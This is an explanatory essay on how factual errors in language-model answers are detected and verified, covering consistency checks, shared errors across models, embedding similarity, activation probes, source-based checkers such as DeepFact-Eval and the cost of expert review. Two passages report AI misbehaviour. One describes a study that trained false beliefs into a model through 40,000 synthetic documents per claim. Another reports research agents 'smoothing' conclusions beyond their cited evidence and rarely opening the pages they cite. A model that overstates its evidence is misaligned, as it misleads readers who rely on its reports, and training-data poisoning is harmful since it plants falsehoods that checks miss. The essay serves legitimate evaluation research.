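If a model is guessing, it may guess differently each time. A consistency check therefore asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in how it chooses the words of its answers, and measures how much the answers differ. The best-known measure, semantic entropy, groups answers with the same meaning, usually with a classifier that tests whether two answers imply each other. It then computes *H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the share of answers in each group. A high *H* means that the answers differ in meaning.

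Suppose a model is asked ten times which year Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin. Five answers give 1928, which is correct, three give 1929, the year he published the discovery, and two give 1927. The entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or about 1.03, so the check would flag the answer as doubtful. If all ten answers gave 1928, the entropy would be −1 × ln 1 = 0. It would also be 0 if all ten gave 1929, so the measure cannot separate facts the model has learned from mistakes it has learned. Google traced the "basilar ganglia" in Med-Gemini's report to the training data, so it may be a mistake of this kind.

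Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call these self-consistent errors. For each question, they took the model's most likely answer, sampled 15 more, and counted an error as self-consistent only if all 16 answers meant the same thing. They tested four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on general trivia and school science questions. The table gives each detector's AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

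| Detector | Errors that vary between samples | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Model's own rating of its answer | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe of internal activations, same dataset | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe of internal activations, other dataset | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

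Semantic entropy fails here almost by definition, because Tan and colleagues selected errors that never varied. Its score often fell below 0.5 because correct answers sometimes vary, so the method rated them as more likely to be wrong than the actual errors. The drop in the other rows is more informative. A model tends to assign high probabilities to the words of a mistake it always makes, and to label that mistake as correct when prompted to check it.

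Tan and colleagues also found that larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about the same number of self-consistent errors or slightly more. If this pattern holds in newer models, consistency checks will catch a shrinking share of the errors that remain. The evidence comes from short answers by 2024 models of up to 72 billion parameters, so it may not apply to current models. Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano (2026) report a newer result consistent with this pattern in *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals*. A measure based on semantic entropy averaged 0.77 on OLMoE, a small 2024 model, but only 0.58 on Gemma 4. They took only five samples per question, so more sampling might have helped.

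### Errors that different models share

Asking a different model works only if that model doesn't make the same mistake, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. Tan and colleagues looked at questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found much more overlap between models' errors. They compared 71 models on about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

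The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, each with only three possible wrong answers. The 9.6% figure includes questions that Llama answered correctly, and it counts an error only if Llama repeated it in every sample. The lower figure is more relevant to a user who asks a second model to check the first, but it comes from a single pair of models, in which the second was five times as large as the first.

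Kim and colleagues also used the best model from each company as a judge, marking other models' answers as correct if they matched the judge's own. This made models weaker than the judge look more accurate than they were, because wrong answers they shared with the judge counted as correct. The effect was often larger for models from the judge's own company.

Some agreement between models on wrong answers is expected, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this by using other models' choices to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. They tested 38 models on ten benchmarks and scored shared errors on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is the maximum. They also measured how differently two models wrote by testing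 how much a file compressor gained from processing their texts together. The shared-error score averaged 0.17 for the pairs that wrote most alike and 0.09 for those that wrote most differently. Choosing a second model that writes differently may therefore help somewhat, but even the pairs that wrote most differently shared more errors than expected by chance.

A majority vote among many models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In the study of Colombian law, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of all 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%, even though for 98.4% of the questions at least one model had the right answer. The vote included several weak models, so a vote among the best few might have done better. The 98.4% also overstates what the models knew, since with 15 models and four options, one model will sometimes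 be right by luck.

Faulty questions can make shared errors look more common than they are. If the answer key is wrong, every well-informed model will appear to make the same mistake. Manrique and colleagues found a few faulty questions among their hardest, including one about a contested legal doctrine and one with an option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

### Similarity measures

Some checkers score an answer by how close it is to the question or to a reference answer. They use an encoder, a model that turns a text into a list of several hundred numbers called an embedding. An embedding works like an arrow in space, and a small angle between two arrows means the texts are similar. Training moves the embeddings of related texts closer together and those of unrelated texts further apart.

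*A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, 2026) illustrates the problem with the question "What is the capital of Australia?", to which "Canberra" is the correct answer and "Sydney" is a common mistake. Both are large Australian cities that appear in similar sentences, so an encoder places both close to the question. Nothing in its training rewards it for placing the true answer closer. Marín argues that a checker that relies on this closeness can't tell the two answers apart, but calls this a working hypothesis and offers no general proof.

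To test the idea, Marín used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that each have a true answer and a false one based on a common misconception. Similarity to the question gave an AUROC of 0.365, so the false answer was usually closer to the question. A classifier that tests whether one text implies another did worse, at 0.311. Marín attributes this to style, because the true answers tend to be longer and more cautious, while the false ones are short and confident. A more flexible classifier trained on the embeddings reached 0.731. Marín thinks it learned these differences in style, which is plausible, but the test can't rule out that the embeddings contain some information about truth.

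Marín also asked a non-expert to answer 212 questions from memory and paired each reply with a correct answer of similar length. Depending on the encoder, the correct answer was closer to the question in 69 to 78% of pairs, where chance is 50%. On a popular set of false answers written by ChatGPT, the same method succeeded in 88 to 97% of cases. Vocabulary made a large difference. An account of CRISPR gene editing that described protein folding was relatively easy to detect because it used terms from another part of biology. An account of Roth IRAs, an American retirement account, invented a tax and an age limit but used the usual financial terms, so its embedding stayed close to that of the correct answer. An answer with only one wrong number should be even harder to detect.

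BERTScore, a common measure for comparing an answer with a reference, has a similar weakness. It gives every word an embedding that depends on its context, matches each word in the answer to the most similar word in the reference, and averages the similarities. Suppose an answer replaces "DNA" with "RNA" in the 12-word clause "there's a very small chance that your DNA gets copied over incorrectly". If the two words have a similarity of 0.8 and the other 11 words match perfectly, the false version scores (11 + 0.8)/12, or 0.98. A correct paraphrase such as "genetic copying carries a slight risk of mistakes" would probably score lower, because fewer of its words match.

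Wang and colleagues found that BERTScore gave scores above 0.85 to plausible but false corrections. It also did poorly at comparing the models in the Colombian law study, where all 15 scored between 0.70 and 0.72 on written answers, although their accuracy on multiple-choice questions ranged from 58% to 91%. In the same study, models whose answers addressed the question most directly tended to be less correct. Relevance was a poor sign of accuracy because nearly all the answers stayed on topic.

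### Detectors that read internal activations

As a language model processes each token (a word or part of a word), every layer of its network produces a list of numbers called activations. These may carry information that the text doesn't show, such as whether the model recalled an answer or made it up. Researchers look for this information with a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input.

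To train a probe, researchers have the model answer many questions and label each answer as right or wrong. They save the activations from a chosen layer, often at the last token of the answer, and fit the probe to predict the labels from them. They then test it on new questions. It is important that these come from a different dataset, because the probe may have learned which topics in the training set are difficult instead of anything about truth. In the study by Tan and colleagues, changing the dataset usually lowered the scores.

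Fonseca and colleagues built a detector that is also meant to locate errors. It works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The detector measures, for example, how evenly the router spreads its choices and how similar the selected experts' outputs are. If the choices are spread evenly or the outputs differ, the model may lack knowledge.

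Researchers trained the detector on news questions from 2024 and 2025. The model answered each question twice, once with supporting evidence and once without. Another model, GLM-5.1, compared the answers with the evidence and marked any false words, which gave every token a label. The detector learned to predict these labels from the internal signals.

The best version of the detector averaged an AUROC of 0.91 across five datasets for whole answers by Gemma 4. For single tokens, the best averages were 0.75 on Gemma 4 and 0.76 on OLMoE. As with model judges, finding the wrong words was harder than noticing that something was wrong. The answers were at most 65 tokens long, much shorter than a typical specialist answer.

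Detecting whether the model had evidence can't explain most of the detector's success. This shortcut could help on two of the datasets, which mixed answers written with and without evidence, because answers with evidence are more often correct. But the detector's average score was not much lower on the other datasets, and it scored 0.84 and 0.87 on two datasets of factual questions without any evidence.

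A more basic limitation is that these detectors mainly pick up uncertainty. Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge that a falsehood learned from training data will look certain. They tested the detector partly on events from 2026 that the models could not have learned about, where most wrong answers are inventions. This part of the test is fair for made-up answers, but it leaves out errors that a model has learned as true.

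Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, studied learned falsehoods by teaching them to a model. For each of 24 false claims, they wrote 40,000 documents that treated it as true, such as articles and textbook passages, and trained Llama 3.3 70B on them together with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Some claims were subtle, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air, and others were blatant, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

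Probes showed that the model represented most of the plausible falsehoods much as it represented things it had really learned. The model also usually failed to spot them when asked to find what was false in a text. It made only a slight difference to tell the model that its training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles. The blatant falsehoods were easier to detect, both in the activations and in the model's answers, probably because they conflict with so much else the model has learned. A subtle factual error conflicts with very little, so a probe is unlikely to flag one that the model has learned thoroughly.

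Models may learn natural misconceptions less firmly than these artificial ones, because the training text often contains corrections too. The detector by Fonseca and colleagues scored 0.97 on Gemma 4's answers to questions from TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions, so it may detect some learned falsehoods. But they used only 200 of the questions, another model supplied the labels, and the detector may have responded to other kinds of mistakes or to the style of the answers.

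Reading a second model's activations can help. Tan and colleagues fed each answer to another model, trained a probe on that model's activations, and combined its score with the original probe's. On self-consistent errors, with training and testing on the same dataset, this raised the AUROC from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. In further tests on Qwen2.5-7B, even a 3-billion-parameter second model improved the result slightly. The best combination gave the original probe's score a weight of 15% when the second model was a 70-billion-parameter Llama, and 0% when it was a 72-billion-parameter Qwen. Most of the improvement from the large models therefore probably came from facts they had learned in training, and it would disappear on any error they had also learned.

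## How much does checking against sources help?

A source-based checker retrieves documents and compares each claim with them. Because its evidence comes from outside the model that wrote the answer, it can catch mistakes the model learned as fact, which consistency checks and probes mostly can't. But it has to find the right document and detect the detail that doesn't match.

*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) describes a standard method for checking a long text by splitting it into small units and scoring each one against a knowledge source. FActScore (2023), an early example, measures the share of an answer's statements that the source supports. SAFE (2024) sends Google several queries about each statement and judges the statement from the short extracts in the search results.

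### One claim, step by step

For *DeepFact*, Huang and colleagues gave PhD students research reports to check, including one on HIV prevention. It said the PILLAR trial had found in 2024 that 75% of American participants preferred CAB-LA, an injection, to daily pills because it was more convenient and carried less stigma. The report cited a press release from ViiV Healthcare, the drug's maker, but the release described two other groups of patients and did not mention PILLAR, the 75% figure or the reasons. Other studies had found similar preferences, so the report seems to have attributed a plausible finding to the wrong trial.

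The expert labelled the sentence as contradicted, partly because the trial was due to run until December 2025. An unfinished trial can publish interim results, so "inconclusive" might have been the safer label. Either way the sentence lacks support, and a checker should flag it. It could lose the error at any of five steps:

1. The checker splits the sentence into claims. If it extracts "75% of participants preferred the injection", it drops the name of the trial, and the error disappears.
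2. It restores missing context, so that each claim makes sense alone. "Participants" has to become "American participants in the PILLAR trial". The report's next sentence says that similar data on another drug are "absent in the sources", which nobody can check without knowing which sources the report used.
3. It searches. A query about patients' preferences may return the other studies and miss the trial's entry in the public registry, which gives its end date.
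4. It compares the claim with the passages. A passage about a similar preference in a different trial matches almost every word, so a checker that accepts a match in topic will pass the claim.
5. It combines the verdicts. If four of five claims pass, a FActScore-style average is 80%, and in a report with hundreds of claims one failure barely changes the score.

Huang and colleagues' stricter rule, which fails a whole sentence if any part fails, keeps the error visible but causes many more false alarms. If a checker correctly passes 80% of true claims and its mistakes are independent, it will pass only 41% (0.8⁴) of entirely true sentences that contain four claims.

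Comparing an answer with its source is hard even when the checker already has the right text. In *Measuring the Groundedness of Legal Question-Answering Systems*, Trautmann, Ostapuk and colleagues (2024) tested this by having GPT-4o plant subtle errors in answers that legal professionals had verified against the retrieved documents. In one correct answer, the duty to preserve evidence ends when the litigation is resolved or when a party no longer reasonably anticipates litigation. In the altered version, the duty could end when the party "files a motion to dismiss".

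Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right on 71.5% of 316 test answers when asked directly whether each answer agreed with the documents. The best result, 77.5%, came when it first listed the claims in both the answer and the documents and then compared the lists. Splitting answers into separate claims doesn't always help. A different method, which broke answers into three-part facts and used older Claude models, did no better than chance, and neither did measuring sentence similarity. Current models would probably do better, but they still seem weak at comparing evidence. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey from August 2026, cites a test in which model judges scored below 55% and were worst at verifying evidence.

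### Cited support and truth

The simplest source-based checker opens only the pages that an answer cites, which catches some errors efficiently. In an example from *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a model wrote that the British competition authority had closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024, but the government page it cited gave the closing date as 3 November. Another report gave the correct price for Synopsys's purchase of Ansys, $35 billion, but cited a page that had never existed. A citation check would reject both claims, although only the first was false.

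AI reports often cite sources that don't fully support their claims. Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, had a model judge compare claims with their cited sources in 100 reports from each of four commercial systems. The judge found that the sources fully supported 55% of Gemini's claims and 71% of OpenAI's, with Perplexity and Qwen in between. For each report, the judge's average score differed from that of three experts by 0.29 on a scale two points wide. That is weak evidence of its reliability on single claims, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average. Fan and colleagues had also adjusted the judge's instructions to match the experts on the same reports.

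Many claims have no citation of their own. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DEER*, trace such claims back to earlier sentences. For each sentence *s*, a model finds the set *R*(*s*) of earlier sentences on which its meaning depends. If *C*(*s*) is the set of citations attached to *s*, the checker uses the sources *V*(*s*) = *C*(*s*) ∪ ⋃ *C*(*r*), where *r* runs over *R*(*s*). In their example, a report cites a source for the statement that multi-junction solar cells have exceeded 45% efficiency in the laboratory. That source is also used to check the next sentence, which attributes the efficiency to layering different semiconductors, and a claim in a later paragraph that the gain will reduce the land needed for solar farms. It is not used to check a claim that the panels can survive a Category 4 hurricane, which inherits no source. An inherited source may not support the claim being checked.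 If the source covers only laboratory efficiency, the claim about land will fail even though the inference is reasonable.

A source can also support a claim that is wrong or out of date. One report that Huang and colleagues studied said that some researchers train dedicated reward models to evaluate long texts. The cited paper described an earlier work this way, but according to the human reviewer, that work had only used existing models as judges. Huang and colleagues' checker read the cited paper and passed the claim.

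In another case, a dataset labelled as true the claim that ADHD drugs do not increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. The supporting abstract reported no increase. Newer studies with longer follow-up found a modest rise in cardiovascular disease, which is a broader outcome. The claim may therefore still be correct as worded, but it would mislead a reader who takes it to mean that the drugs pose no risk to the heart.

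Selective use of evidence is harder to detect, because each cited source may support the claim it is cited for. Singha Roy and colleagues call one form of it "smoothing", where a model draws a firmer or broader conclusion than the evidence allows. In one example, a report concluded that generating images from tokens looked more promising than an approach based on Stable Diffusion, a well-known image generator. One of the cited papers found that people rated its token-based model above a version of Stable Diffusion, but that the model scored lower on an automatic test. A checker looking only for support would have stopped after finding the human ratings.

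To measure smoothing, Singha Roy and colleagues search every cited document twice for each main conclusion, once for supporting evidence and once for evidence that limits or contradicts it. They group the findings by topic, and a model judge rates the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. On one of their four sets of questions, 27% of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions scored 3 or more, a level they consider materially misleading, compared with 52% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. These shares may be too high, since a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the judge's scores of 3 or more, but the differences between systems are large.

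Part of the cause is that the models rarely opened the pages they cited. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of them and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%, and both otherwise relied on search results. Singha Roy and colleagues then gave each model the full text of its cited documents and told it to match its claims to the strength of the evidence. The share of conclusions scoring 3 or more fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet. Providing only the documents or only the instructions helped much less.

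To establish whether a claim is true, a checker has to look beyond the answer's citations. In *CompareDR*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) open the cited pages first and search further if those don't settle the question. Huang and colleagues check claims against the wider literature from the start.

### How DeepFact-Eval works

The checker DeepFact-Eval takes a sentence and the whole report in which it appears. It first extracts the context needed to understand the sentence, such as the definition of an abbreviation from ten pages earlier. It then writes up to five broad search queries, retrieves documents through Google, and has a smaller model summarise each document.

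A summary is likely to leave out the detail that a subtle factual error depends on. DeepFact-Eval therefore writes follow-up questions for each document and searches the document for the answers. For the PILLAR claim, these questions might be which study a press release describes and whether it reports a preference rate. If the evidence is still insufficient, DeepFact-Eval repeats the cycle once with new queries. It then gives a verdict with reasons from the documents.

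Huang and colleagues compared the checker with four older checkers that rely on snippets (SAFE, VeriScore, Factcheck-GPT and FIRE) and with two general research agents. The test set had 621 claims. The label "unsupported" covers both contradicted and inconclusive claims.

The table gives precision and recall for supported claims, not for errors. Precision is the share of passed claims that are supported, and recall is the share of supported claims that pass. The last column is an estimate from the other three. All the checkers ran on GPT-4.1 except where the table names GPT-5.

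| Checker | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Unsupported claims passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 71.9% | 37.0% | 23% |
| Factcheck-GPT | 55.0% | 67.7% | 51.2% | 39% |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 76.3% | 40.6% | 20% |
| FIRE | 58.5% | 69.2% | 58.3% | 41% |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 66.7% | 98.9% | 78% |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 85.7% | 88.2% | 25% |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2% | 87.9% | 91.9% | 20% |

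About 59% of the claims were supported, so accepting every claim without checking it would have been at least as accurate as using any of the four snippet-based checkers. The checkers caught many unsupported claims but also rejected a large share of the supported ones. Huang and colleagues explain that these checkers often default to "unsupported" when a search fails, and that the evidence for a research claim is rarely in a single passage. The strict rule for combining verdicts probably also lowered the checkers' accuracy, since they split each sentence into several claims.

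GPT-Researcher, a general research agent, made the opposite mistake. It passed nearly every supported claim but also more than three quarters of the unsupported ones, because it accepted sources that were only on the same topic. SmolAgents, the other agent, had almost the same accuracy, at 68.8%. GPT-Researcher's accuracy was much higher than SAFE's, but mostly because it accepted more claims in a set where most claims are supported. If supported and unsupported claims counted equally, GPT-Researcher and SAFE would both be right about 60% of the time, compared with 82% for DeepFact-Eval on the same model.

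More searching alone does not seem to explain DeepFact-Eval's advantage. GPT-Researcher did slightly worse, at 68.3%, when it had a larger search budget. A cheaper version of DeepFact-Eval, which checks ten related claims together, costs about as much per claim as GPT-Researcher and still reached 76.3%. The questions about details are a likely reason for the advantage, but Huang and colleagues did not test the checker without them.

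### How many errors still get through

The GPT-4.1 version of DeepFact-Eval passed roughly 21% of unsupported claims, which is the important number for a reader. Huang and colleagues don't report this share, so I estimated it from their other figures. There were 120 planted errors, and 27% of the other 501 claims were also unsupported, which makes about 255 unsupported claims and 366 supported ones. The checker's recall was 88.2%, so it passed about 323 supported claims. Its precision was 85.7%, so it passed about 377 claims in total, of which about 54 were unsupported.

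The accuracy figure gives a slightly higher estimate, with the checker passing 24% of unsupported claims. An accuracy of 83.4% means about 103 mistakes. In 43 of these, the checker rejected a supported claim, and in the remaining 60 or so it passed an unsupported one.

It is also possible to do without the count of 255. If *s* is the share of claims that are supported, the two kinds of mistake must add up to the overall error rate:

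*s*(1 − *R*) + *sR*(1 − *P*)/*P* = 1 − *A*

Here *A* is accuracy, *P* precision and *R* recall. Solving for *s* gives 0.63, so 25% of unsupported claims pass. The table uses this method for every row. The published figures aren't perfectly consistent, but all three calculations give a share between a fifth and a quarter. For the GPT-5 version it is about a fifth.

Suppose DeepFact-Eval checks 100 claims, of which 27 are unsupported. At these rates, the GPT-4.1 version would pass 64 supported claims and about 6 unsupported ones. If the reader accepts only the claims that pass, the unsupported share would fall from 27% to about 9%. The checker would flag about 30 claims, including 9 supported ones. This is a large improvement, but a reader who treats a pass as proof will still accept some false claims.

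Some of those false claims will be subtle factual errors. One report listed a dataset called Natural Questions among a research agent's "multi-hop" test sets, in which each answer requires combining several facts. Most of the questions in that dataset ask for a single fact. DeepFact-Eval confirmed the dataset names and the use of a model judge, but it did not catch the error and passed the sentence. As with the PILLAR claim, most of the sentence matched the evidence.

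### Did the checker help to write its own answer key?

These scores may overstate DeepFact-Eval's accuracy, because its verdicts influenced the answer key. In two of the three rounds of revision, the experts reviewed those verdicts and changed their own labels when they found the evidence convincing. If an expert accepted a false verdict, DeepFact-Eval would be scored as correct and any checker that disagreed would be scored as wrong. SmolAgents supplied the verdicts in the other round, and the remaining checkers supplied none.

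Datasets that DeepFact-Eval did not help label provide a fairer test. SciFact contains scientific claims with abstracts that support or refute them, and Factcheck-Bench contains claims from models' answers to general questions. DeepFact-Eval agreed with the original labels on 84.6% of 188 SciFact claims and 82.0% of 200 Factcheck-Bench claims. The tasks differ too much to compare these results directly with the 83.4%, but the results make it unlikely that DeepFact-Eval's success comes mainly from having shaped the labels. On ExpertQA, whose labels come from specialists, it agreed on only 55% of 200 claims.

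Huang and colleagues then examined the disagreements and concluded that many of the original labels were wrong. For example, SciFact labels the claim that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer as true. The abstract reported no convincing association for common variants of the gene, but it also reported that a rare mutation was more frequent in patients than in healthy people. The claim leaves out the word "common", so DeepFact-Eval was right to reject it.

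After reviewing the 29 disagreements between the checker and SciFact's labels, Huang and colleagues estimate the checker's accuracy at 94.7%, which is less certain than it looks. They counted 12 disagreements in the checker's favour because the abstract did not support the label. This is generous, since an unsupported label isn't necessarily false. Experts could settle only 10 of the other 17 and sided with the checker on 4. Huang and colleagues applied that 40% rate to all 17. Because they reviewed only disagreements, any claim that both the checker and the label got wrong still counts as correct.

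The corrected figure for Factcheck-Bench is harder to interpret. The paper reports 93.0%, but it also attributes 32 of the 36 disagreements to probable errors in the labels, which would imply 98%. Huang and colleagues judged these cases themselves. On ExpertQA, independent experts who saw neither verdict agreed with the checker on 28 of 30 disputed claims, but they could use language models and might have picked up the same mistakes from them. The uncorrected agreement of 82 to 85% on the first two datasets is therefore safer to rely on than the corrected scores, although it probably understates the checker's accuracy.

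### How AI companies grade factual errors

AI companies also use automatic graders to measure how often their models make factual errors. Aigazine reports that OpenAI used a grading model with web search to check GPT-5.2's answers to thousands of prompts resembling real ChatGPT conversations. The grader marked 0.8% of claims as incorrect and 5.8% of responses as containing at least one major error.

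With so few errors, the result depends heavily on the grader. DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 rejected about 8% of supported claims. A grader that did the same could not have reported an error rate of 0.8%, even for a perfect model. OpenAI's grader must therefore either be much more accurate on these conversations, which is plausible because everyday claims are easier to check, or have a much higher threshold for marking a claim wrong. A grader that flags only clear contradictions would rarely reject a correct claim, but it would miss many subtle factual errors. Measuring how often the grader agrees with specialists would help distinguish these possibilities.

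OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. GPT-6 Astra was substantially less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to repeat the flagged error or to make any error at all. OpenAI's description of the test does not explain how it graded the answers or how well the grades matched human judgments. The test is also limited in what it can show about subtle factual errors, because users can flag only the errors they notice. For example, a user would rarely flag an answer that named the wrong gene unless that user was a geneticist.

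The same system card reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 64.7 out of 100, adjusted for length, on HealthBench Professional, a test of answers to clinicians. Graders score each answer against a list of criteria for that question. OpenAI adjusts for length because longer answers have more chances to meet the criteria that add points. An answer could score high for covering the right points and still contain a wrong dose, unless one of the criteria covers that dose.

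Short questions with known answers avoid much of this difficulty. The grader only has to compare a short answer with the key, so its verdicts should be more reliable than judgments about a long report. One such test is SimpleQA Verified, a factuality test that Google adapted from one by OpenAI. Claude Mythos Preview answered 70.2% of its questions correctly, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a guide to Anthropic's system card for the model. But such a test measures whether a model can recall isolated facts, not how often it puts a wrong one into a long and otherwise sound answer.

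## What does it take to verify a specialist answer?

Verifying a specialist answer takes qualified people, time, access to the right sources, and money for experts or computing. More of one can't always make up for a lack of another. On *GPQA*, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, time and web access did little for people without the subject knowledge. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that skilled people from outside the field got only 34% right, although they spent more than 30 minutes per question on average and could search the web freely. Guessing would have scored 25%. People who had or were working towards a PhD in the field got 65%.

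Finding people with that knowledge takes work. Huang and colleagues required the students in *DeepFact* to have both published and reviewed papers in their area. Recchia and colleagues hired 20 scientists, 17 of them with PhDs, to check solutions to *GPQA* questions. Some of the scientists still said they lacked the expertise for particular questions, which then went to someone else.

### Minutes or seconds per claim

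In *FindTheFlaws*, clinicians spent a median of 29 minutes per question choosing their own answer, looking things up and evaluating GPT-4's answer. Two clinicians worked on each of the 319 questions, so the total was about 300 hours if the mean was also close to 29 minutes.

Checking the 944 claims in *DeepFact* took more than 400 expert-hours, or about 25 minutes per claim. This includes a first check and three later rounds in which experts reviewed a model's objections. On the test set, the first check took 65.5% of the time. If that share holds for the whole dataset, the first check took about 17 minutes per claim on average. Huang and colleagues found that a difficult claim could take hours.

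In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026), two annotators with master's degrees in computer science needed only 10 to 20 seconds per claim or action to audit the records of 20 research sessions by AI agents. The records contained about 8,800 claims and actions, and one pass through them took 25 to 50 hours.

The tasks were very different. Zhan and colleagues' annotators checked whether software had split the text correctly, whether each action served the user's request, and whether a later error depended on an earlier one. They already had nearly everything they needed and mostly judged faithfulness to a record. The experts in *DeepFact* had to find the evidence themselves and decide whether it was good enough. Zhan and colleagues also had to confirm that 25 altered questions had no answer, for example because no real person met all the conditions. Confirming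 each one took about 30 minutes, roughly a hundred times as long as checking an item in the audit.

### Cost per claim

Huang and colleagues paid their experts about $30 an hour, so a 17-minute check cost about $8.50. Their automatic checker, DeepFact-Eval, cost $1.16 per claim with GPT-4.1 at December 2025 prices. Most of that was for reading about 517,000 tokens per claim, roughly the length of four novels.

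Checking ten related claims together shares the reading among them and cuts the cost to $0.21 per claim, but accuracy falls from 83.4% to 76.3%. Nearly all of the loss comes from missed errors, since the checker passes about as many supported claims as before (89% instead of 88%). The share of unsupported claims that pass rises from about 25% to 44%, estimated from the published accuracy, precision and recall. Checking claims in groups of five costs $0.30 per claim and passes about 39% of the unsupported ones.

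Zhan and colleagues reduced costs in a different way. A small classifier first tests whether a passage implies the claim and gives a verdict only if it is more than 99% confident. A language model checks the remaining claims. The classifier settled about 40% of the claims in two test sets. Its verdicts were right 98.5% of the time in a general set, but only 90.1% of the time in a scientific one. On both sets, the two models together were still slightly more accurate than the language model alone.

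### A budget for a report of 100 claims

Suppose someone wants to check a research report that contains 100 claims. The estimates below rest on these assumptions:

- Of the 100 claims, 27 are unsupported, the same share as in *DeepFact*'s test set without the planted errors. Huang and colleagues sampled risky claims more heavily, so a whole report would probably contain fewer.
- An expert needs 17 minutes per claim and earns $30 an hour. The table also shows the cost at $200 an hour, a hypothetical rate for a senior professional.
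- An expert working alone accepts every supported claim and catches 53% of the unsupported ones. This is the lower of the two estimates from the students' results, and probably the more realistic one.
- The model is DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1, which passes 88% of supported claims and between a fifth and a quarter of unsupported ones.
- Every source is free to read, and the time spent reading the verdicts costs nothing.

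| Plan | Expert hours | Cost at $30 an hour | Cost at $200 an hour | Unsupported claims missed (of 27) | Supported claims flagged (of 73) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts check every claim | 28 | $850 | $5,700 | 13 | 0 |
| Model checks every claim singly | 0 | $116 | $116 | 6 | 9 |
| Model checks claims in groups of ten | 0 | $21 | $21 | 11 | 8 |
| Model screens, experts check the 30 flagged claims | 8.5 | $371 | $1,800 | 6 to 16 | 0 |

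Checking each claim separately with the model finds more errors than the experts do, at about a seventh of the cost. The difference in cost is more certain than the difference in errors found, because the experts were tested on planted errors and the model on a mix of planted and natural ones, and the model's own verdicts influenced the answer key. This approach also leaves the reader with 30 flagged claims, nine of which are correct, and no one to identify which nine.

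The number of errors left after screening depends on how the experts treat the model's flags. If they ignore its evidence and judge the 21 correctly flagged claims from scratch, they will wrongly accept about 10 of them. With the 6 errors the model missed, the report will contain about 16, more than if the experts had checked everything without a model, because both the model and an expert have to catch an error. If the experts study the model's evidence and uphold every correct flag, only the 6 missed errors will remain.

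Screening with the cheaper grouped check would save $95, or about three hours of expert pay at the lower rate. But about five more errors would never reach an expert, so the saving is probably not worth it.

The experts could also check some of the 70 claims that the model passed. Checking a random 20 would cost another $170. Those 20 would contain about two errors, and an expert working alone would find one of them. Because this is expensive, it makes sense to choose the claims that matter most. Huang and colleagues rated importance on a five-point scale, from irrelevant text to claims whose removal would break the report's argument. In their example of how to divide a sample, 75% of the claims come from the top two levels.

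These plans check only the sentences in the report, so none of them would reliably find a missing qualifier or an omitted result that makes the whole report misleading.

### What a checker loses without the right source

An abstract usually gives a study's main result but leaves out many of its conditions, which can mislead even the people who write answer keys. *SciFact*, whose labels rest on abstracts, marks as false the claim that bone marrow cells contribute to adults' macrophages, a type of immune cell. The abstract is accurate, but it covers only bone marrow transplants in which the donor cells developed poorly. Huang and colleagues' reviewers changed the label to true because marrow cells do supply macrophages in some tissues and conditions.

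Reading only abstracts can also leave a dispute unresolved. The experts left 7 of the 17 disputed *SciFact* claims undecided after seeing only each side's reasoning and an abstract. The full papers might have settled some of these, though others may be open questions in the field. To measure properly how much is lost by reading only abstracts, the same checker would have to judge the same claims twice, once with abstracts and once with full papers. Huang and colleagues did not do this.

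Even a full paper must be current and apply to the place in question. A drug dose that was correct under last year's guideline can be wrong under this year's, and a filing deadline can differ between states. If the claim names no place or date, the checker has to guess which source applies. *Factcheck-Bench* labels the claim "Lawson was first established in 1975" as true. This is correct for the Japanese company, but the brand goes back to an American dairy store from 1939.

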